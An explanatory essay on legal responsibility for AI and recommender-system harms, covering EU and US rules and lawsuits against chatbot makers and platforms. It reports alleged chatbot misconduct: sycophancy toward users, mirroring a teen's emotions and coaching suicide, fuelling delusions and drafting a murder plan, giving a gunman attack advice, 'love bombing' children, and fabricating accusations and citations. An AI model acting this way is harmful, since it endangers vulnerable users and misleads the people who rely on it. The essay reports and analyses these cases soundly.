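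In the example, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the careers assistant, and the supermarket is the deployer. If the supermarket had built the assistant itself, it would be both the assistant's provider and its deployer. The applicants have no duties under the Act, and neither does anyone else who uses a chatbot for private purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the laboratory to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The laboratory must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. A separate article also requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to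 affect society as a whole.

The software company must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI. As long as the assistant only answers questions about jobs, the Act requires little else of either the software company or the supermarket.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose the supermarket starts using the assistant to rank applicants. Recruitment is one of the uses the Act treats as high-risk, along with others such as credit scoring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

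- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The supermarket has done the third, so it now has to manage the ranking system's risks (including foreseeable misuse), check the quality of any training data, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. This seems fair, because the supermarket chose the new purpose and the software company may not know about it.

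But the supermarket didn't build the assistant and may not know where it fails. The 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore require the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The software company owes the supermarket none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its assistant into a high-risk system. Many providers will probably add such a clause to their terms.

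A different test applies to companies that retrain a general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that such a company can become the provider of a new model if it uses about a third as much computing power as the original training took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases. The threshold keeps small firms from becoming providers when they fine-tune a model for their own business, but computing power is a poor measure of danger because someone can train away a downloaded model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

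### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

If the supermarket had instead bought a system designed to rank applicants, it would have only a deployer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* would require it to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic records for at least six months. The supermarket would also have to report serious incidents, stop using the system if it had reason to think the system was dangerous, and tell applicants that a high-risk system was helping to make decisions about them.

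The people who oversee the system must have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. This helps prevent the moral crumple zone, but the article doesn't mention time, so a well-trained employee could still be too rushed to catch most mistakes.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

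| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

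A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with an exception for systems that public authorities use. A company could therefore avoid the rules by selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaving it largely unchanged. The boundaries of the roles are also unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain and on what counts as a substantial modification.

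### A ban that treats makers and users differently

The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 are the clearest legal answer so far to who is responsible when an AI system amplifies a user's aim. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the system's design makes that result foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The regulation gives refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples of such measures. The measures must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

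A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator to make lawful pictures does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces an illegal image.

Whether a deployer violates the ban therefore depends on its aims, while for a provider it also depends on what the provider could foresee and control. A provider can't defend itself by arguing that its system only amplified what the user wanted. But someone using a system for personal purposes doesn't count as a "deployer", so a teenager at home who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate may fall outside the ban. Criminal law may apply instead.

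An older ban, in force since February 2025, deals with redirection. It covers AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This threshold is high, and the slanted writing assistants in the experiments would hardly reach it.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mostly leaves compensation to other laws. The most important is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new text expressly includes software, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

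Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These powers partly address the complaint that developers hold the evidence against them.

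Several of the directive's rules bear directly on the supply chain:

- The maker of a defective component, which could include an AI model, can be liable along with the maker of the finished product.
- Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer.
- A manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the amount.
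- Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim, so the $60,000 cap in the example would bind only the supermarket.

The applicant with asthma could therefore sue the software company directly. They might still lose, because under the recitals information is not a product. A book that gives dangerous advice, for example, isn't legally defective. A chatbot is software, but its answer harmed the applicant, so courts will have to decide whether a bad answer is a defect in the software or only bad information.

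The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so an applicant wrongly rejected by the ranking system can't claim lost wages under the directive. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside the course of business.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims of that kind by making it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect agreement, so the rejected applicant has to rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

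### Rules for feeds

The EU regulates recommender systems mainly through its Digital Services Act. Every online platform except the smallest must explain in its terms the main factors that determine what users see and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess whether their ranking systems create systemic risks, and reduce those risks. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

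The right to a feed without profiling lets users opt out of engagement ranking, but it doesn't give them a feed that follows their considered wishes. It may also have less effect than its supporters hope, since switching off X's algorithm didn't measurably change users' political opinions. The duty to reduce systemic risks goes further because it can require a platform to change the ordinary feed.

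In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over misleading verification badges, advertising records and access to data, not ranking. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X's recommender systems. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok can contest this accusation, which attributes compulsive use partly to design.

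Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office also enforces the AI Act against AI systems built into the largest platforms and against assistants whose provider developed the underlying model. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose penalties that grow daily until the company obeys.

### American laws already in force

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. Existing duties come mostly from the states and from general law.

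California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, also requires such a procedure and regular reminders, but it extends the reminders to adults and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. California's law exempts bots that only do customer service, so it is unlikely to apply to the careers assistant.

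These laws cover a few foreseeable emergencies. They don't require an operator to measure whether its chatbot flatters users or reinforces their delusions. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may do little for someone who already knows that and trusts it anyway.

Another California law, also in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The law doesn't specify which of the three should pay.

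California also requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

### Proposals that are not yet law

Congress has produced many AI bills and passed few. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 that had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, none of which had reached the House floor. Three proposals to regulate the most powerful models were pending in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

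| Proposal | Who would test the models | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for developers |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits the agent that invents a false deadline to sell phone contracts, but it doesn't obviously fit a man who tells a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

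A different proposal would cover him. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties argued in September that both the makers and the users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Users who commit fraud with AI already face prosecution, so the larger change would be for makers. Criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so legislators would have to decide whether knowing that some of its users are committing fraud is enough to make a maker criminally liable.

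Florida's attorney general, who has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting, wants a state law aimed only at companies. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity". The law's reach would depend largely on what "participate" means. A chatbot that plans an attack with someone clearly participates more than one that answers a factual question about guns, but many conversations will fall in between.

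Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give chatbot developers and deployers a duty of care that would require them to prevent foreseeable harm to children and publish safety test results, partly because the threat of lawsuits may come too late. The companion-chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and other firms may license its technology.

Congress has been divided all year over whether federal law should override state law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a plan to do so. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* found that another version could override state laws on frontier developers but not those on companion chatbots. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

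### Who owes what in December 2026

The table includes only contracts in common use and laws already passed.

| | Usual contract terms | EU law | American state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Covers business customers' copyright claims | Documents the model; the largest also reduce systemic risks | In California, the largest publish safety plans |
| Company that builds the assistant | Follows the usage policy | Discloses that it is an AI; pays for defects in products sold after 9 December 2026 | For companion chatbots, crisis procedures and reminders |
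| Deployer | Follows the supplier's terms | From December 2027, oversees and monitors high-risk systems | The same, if it operates a companion chatbot |
| Large platform | Writes its own terms | Explains its ranking, offers a feed without profiling, reduces systemic risks | Varies by state |
| Private user | Accepts the terms | No duties under the AI Act | General law only |

Private users have hardly any duties specific to AI, though the popular version of the amplification view would suggest the opposite. Legislators have mostly written new rules for companies and relied on the ordinary law on fraud, threats and other wrongs to govern users.

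The fewest rules apply when an assistant gradually changes what its users believe. The EU requires large platforms to examine how their feeds affect public debate, but a chatbot that is a little too agreeable breaks no specific rule unless the harm is severe. The code of practice that many leading developers have signed under the AI Act does list harmful manipulation among the systemic risks they must assess. That may cover a model that can persuade millions of people of a falsehood, but probably not one that repeatedly tells a single user that their suspicions are correct.

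## How courts divide responsibility after harm

American courts have received many lawsuits over feeds and chatbots but have decided few of them. In March 2026 juries found social media companies liable for harming young users. No jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot's developer is liable for a user's suicide or crime.

News reports about these lawsuits mostly describe their early stages. A complaint contains only allegations. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. A judge who lets a claim proceed therefore hasn't found it to be true. After that, the parties may settle, or a judge or jury may decide the case, and the loser can appeal.

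### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence in the United States has to show four things:

- *Duty*: the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
- *Breach*: the defendant didn't take that care. In a product liability suit, the claimant can show instead that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was practical.
- *Causation*: the breach or defect led to the harm.
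- *Damage*: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

The claimant has to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true. Causation has two parts. First, either the harm wouldn't have happened without the breach, or the breach was a substantial factor in causing it. Second, the harm must be closely enough connected to the breach for liability to be fair, which lawyers call legal or proximate causation. This usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm.

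Statistics alone rarely prove that a feed harmed a particular person. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers develop an eating disorder without a certain app feature, and 15 in every 100,000 do with it (both figures are invented). The feature then accounts for a third of the cases among its users, so it probably didn't cause any given claimant's illness. Statistics alone would pass the test only if the feature more than doubled the risk. Claimants therefore also rely on medical records, witnesses and the company's internal documents. Chatbot cases have better evidence because a transcript shows what the user asked and how the system replied, though it can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

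### When the user's own act breaks the chain

Defendants often argue that a crime or suicide is a "superseding cause", meaning a later act that breaks the legal link between their conduct and the harm. American courts have traditionally accepted this argument in many cases. It is close to Hart and Honoré's view of free and deliberate acts.

The main exception covers acts that the defendant should have guarded against. If a landlord ignores a broken lock after several burglaries, the next burglar's free choice doesn't excuse the landlord, because the risk of burglary was the reason to mend the lock. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's highest court applied similar reasoning to a radio station that offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced each other to find him, and one forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station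 had to pay because its contest made reckless driving foreseeable.

Courts have also made exceptions for suicide, such as when the defendant had custody of the person or caused the mental state that led to the death.

Liability depends largely on how specifically the defendant had to foresee the user's act. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that some of them are suicidal or violent, but it may have had no reason to suspect a particular user. Claimants therefore stress the general risk, while developers stress what they knew about the individual.

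### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Many suits against internet companies end before a court considers causation because of Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not Facebook. A company has no such protection for content it helped create.

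A chatbot fits this rule poorly because it composes sentences that nobody else wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection for this reason. A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and answered a user's prompt. That argument seems stronger when an assistant accurately quotes a web page than when it writes a suicide note.

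Whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers is less settled than Stan (2026) suggests in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the developer in the best-known chatbot case relied on free speech instead.

### Who speaks when a feed recommends a post

Feeds are harder to classify, because users write the posts and the company chooses who sees them.

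In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by relatives of a man whom an Islamic State gunman had killed in an Istanbul nightclub. They argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided terrorism by hosting and recommending the group's content. The court found that the ranking systems treated this content like any other and that the companies had no special connection to the attack. This reasoning comes close to the amplification view, but the court was interpreting an anti-terrorism law that requires knowing and substantial help. It didn't decide whether a company could be negligent for designing a ranking system carelessly, and in a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, it declined to rule on whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

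The next year, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided that Section 230 doesn't always protect platforms. *Anderson v. TikTok* concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after trying a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother alleged that TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge to Nylah. The Supreme Court had recently described curating a feed as a platform's own expression, so the appeals judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 didn't cover it. The ruling let the suit continue, but it didn't decide whether TikTok had caused the death.

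Other courts disagree. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in Charleston in 2015 alleged that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the killer. A federal appeals court in Virginia dismissed her case, ruling that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. Later that year, a New York appeals court ruled similarly, by three votes to two, in suits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority added that even if ranking were the platform's own speech, the First Amendment would protect it.

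Until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, the result depends partly on where someone sues. *Anderson* seems to describe feeds more accurately, since companies choose the weights that determine what people see. That doesn't settle the legal question, because a newspaper editor also chooses what goes on the front page.

### The design trials of 2026

Claimants can avoid much of this dispute by suing over features instead of posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after three young men died in a high-speed car crash. One had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because the claim concerned the company's own design and did not depend on what anyone had posted. Claimants use the same strategy in suits over endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

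In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted such a claim against Meta and YouTube. It found them liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Five days later, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube had also appealed. The appeals seem to be pending, so a higher court could reverse the verdict.

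The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden its knowledge that adults were sexually exploiting children through its services. Stan puts the social media verdicts at $375 million, nearly all of it presumably from New Mexico.

The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for a user's habit even though she opened the app herself each time. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and another claimant might have weaker evidence that a feed caused her illness.

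### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that they had designed the chatbots to "love bomb" children and keep them online for as long as possible.

In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway wasn't prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. She also held that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but a tendency to declare love for the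 user is part of the design and is also expressed entirely in words.

Google also had to remain in the case. Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology for the product and knowingly helped its makers. If the case had gone to trial, it might have shown how courts divide responsibility between a chatbot company and the companies that helped it.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google instead agreed in principle to settle several suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The suits involved the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The terms were confidential, and the companies did not admit liability (OpenClassActions, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*).

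So no court has decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, whether its words were protected speech, or whether Google shared responsibility. Conway's ruling remains useful to other claimants, but other judges don't have to follow it. The settlement amounts are secret, so they can't guide insurers or future claimants. Settlements can also skew how the law develops. If companies settle the suits they are most likely to lose, the suits that reach a verdict will tend to be weaker, and later courts may learn little about strong claims.

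### Suits over suicide and delusion

OpenAI faces the largest group of chatbot cases. Frances and Pierre (2026) count at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors. Seven of the ten died by suicide. By June 2026, Stan had counted more than 20 suits against OpenAI alone.

Many of these suits concern sycophancy. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In one suicide case, Tech Justice Law, which represents Joshua Enneking's mother, alleges in *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that the model mirrored his emotions and eventually coached him through a plan to kill himself.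 California courts now handle such suits in one coordinated proceeding.

In another suicide case, brought by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm. ChatGPT also directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted, according to OpenAI's court filing, as quoted by AEI, a think tank. If this is accurate, it helps OpenAI on the question of breach, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger. A jury might then ask why the conversations continued.

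Other claimants allege that ChatGPT changed what a user believed and then helped them act on that belief. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to murder him and get away with it. If a jury believed this, the argument that she alone supplied the aim would fail.

In a case with no crime or suicide, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. By their account, she wasn't trying to harm herself, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that her own choice broke the chain of causation.

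Rulings in these cases have mostly concerned procedure. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge allowed a suit by the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself to proceed while his mother's estate pursued a separate case in state court. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had driven the man to murder.

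### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida made ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, 2026). It also sued Sam Altman personally and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded experts' warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

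Florida may avoid the hardest part of the families' cases, because a state can seek penalties for deceiving the public without proving that the deception caused a particular death. So far, the courts have decided only where to hear the dispute. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to a Florida state court in September because the federal court lacked jurisdiction.

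### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the murders, has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued Ikner and OpenAI in May 2026.

State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had told the gunman which time and place would produce the most victims and what gun and ammunition to use. According to Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, ChatGPT also told him that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved. The Florida Phoenix, a news site, reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT from the 13 months before the shooting. The night before, he wrote to ChatGPT that he believed God had given up on him.

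The table sets Joshi's allegations beside OpenAI's answers. Most of the allegations come from *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (Waagmeester, 2026). OpenAI's answers come from a public statement and a motion to dismiss one of the suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the motion.

| | Joshi's allegation | OpenAI's answer |
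|---|---|---|
| Duty | OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert a person to a specific plan for imminent harm | It had no duty to warn |
| Breach or defect | ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots", or OpenAI never designed it to | ChatGPT gave factual answers and did not encourage harm |
| Factual causation | The conversations fed Ikner's delusions and emboldened him | The information was widely available on the internet |
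| Legal causation | Harm was foreseeable from a system designed to keep users engaged | It could not have known what the gunman planned |

OpenAI's point about public information is strongest against the claim that ChatGPT taught the gunman something. A student could have learned when the student union is busy by walking past it at lunchtime. If he would have found the other facts elsewhere too, ChatGPT added little to what he could have done without it.

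The availability of the same facts through a search engine is a much weaker defense against the claim that the conversations emboldened him, because a search engine doesn't reply to someone's despair for a year. But Joshi has to show that ChatGPT influenced his decision, since someone who already intends to kill may use an agreeable chatbot without needing its encouragement. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* notes that it remains unclear how far ChatGPT's replies influenced the decision, if at all.

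The dispute over knowledge is partly about what it means for a company to know something. OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the shooting, and nobody has shown that an employee read the messages beforehand, though its software had processed all of them. Joshi's lawyers argue that the messages together would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning an attack. A developer could avoid liability by not reading messages if knowledge required a human reader, but treating processing as knowledge would mean that the developer knew about every threat, joke and crime novel its users typed.

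If Joshi wins, the court may still have to divide the damages. Suppose they are $10 million and a jury finds OpenAI 10 percent at fault. If the court divided the damages by fault, OpenAI would owe $1 million, and Joshi would probably never collect the rest from Ikner. But Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997, in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald*, that a negligent business can't reduce its share by blaming the criminal it should have guarded against. A 2023 law changed this for property owners. If the older rule applies to a chatbot's developer, OpenAI could owe all $10 million.

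OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. Joshi responded in October that it doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss her suit, so her claims remain allegations. Survivors have filed further suits, including one by Reese Gourley, which Sutton (2026) describes in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

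### A case in which staff had seen the warning signs

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user who had repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff discussed calling the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI says its reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning", according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

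Edelson (2026), the law firm representing some of the families, alleges that OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance. The known facts support the narrower claim that OpenAI knew the account was alarming.

The families and the province are suing OpenAI in California, where a 1976 ruling, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, requires psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. It also claims that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A judge has ordered the release of most of the conversations, so outsiders can begin to check these claims. She doesn't seem to have ruled on whether the suits may proceed.

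A therapist knows each patient, whereas a developer would have to search for dangerous users among a vast number of harmless ones. If 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users were planning an attack, and a detector caught 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the others, reporting everyone it flagged would send the police the names of 45 would-be attackers and about 5,000 innocent people. A court could impose a narrower duty that applies only after trained staff have read the conversations and concluded that someone is dangerous. That duty would affect far fewer people and might cover Tumbler Ridge, though not the Florida shooting on the facts known so far. It would also give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, unless the law required some review.

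### Deployers and users

Courts have given firmer answers in smaller cases. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. The tribunal didn't need to know who had built the software or why it made the mistake. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how simple a case against a deployer can be when a customer relies on its chatbot.

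In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued in Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist about an embezzlement accusation against him that it had made up. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial because the journalist hadn't believed the claim, ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss. Nobody had relied on the false claim about Walters, whereas Moffatt lost money because he relied on what Air Canada's chatbot told him.

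Users are responsible for AI output when they have a duty to check it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the decisions after the court and the other side had questioned whether they existed. Judges have since penalised many others for the same mistake. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, so it is no defence that the tool invented the cases. The judge in *Mata* saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, as long as lawyers make sure their filings are accurate.
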